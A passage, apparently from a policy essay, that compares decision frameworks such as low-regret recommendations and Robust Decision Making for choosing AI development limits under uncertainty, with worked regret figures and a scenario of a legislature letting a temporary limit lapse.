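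"Low-regret" can also have a looser meaning. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues require each measure to be cheap, or clearly useful, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely. This test keeps regret low in the future shown in the left-hand column of the table, but not necessarily in the other two. Having no limit would pass because its regret in the left-hand column is 0, even though its regret is 60 if AI is dangerous and the rival would have slowed down. The recommendations do include preparing for a slowdown, which would help in those other two futures, but the test doesn't require it.

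With Robust Decision Making, analysts don't have to agree on probabilities, but they still have to agree on the losses. For a dangerous AI, the losses come from models like those above, which use unmeasured numbers for enmity or the productivity of safety research. Analysts can vary these numbers, but running a model thousands of times won't reveal an important factor it leaves out.

Analysts using this method can include futures in which institutions don't work well. In the example, Congress might let the renewable limit lapse after six months even though inspectors report that the rival is slowing down. The government would then have paid for inspections but got only the six-month limit, with a loss of 52 and a regret of 32, which is slightly worse than if it had chosen the six-month limit at the start. Records of how often legislatures renew temporary laws could help analysts judge how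 likely this is, and they are much easier to find than data on AI takeovers.
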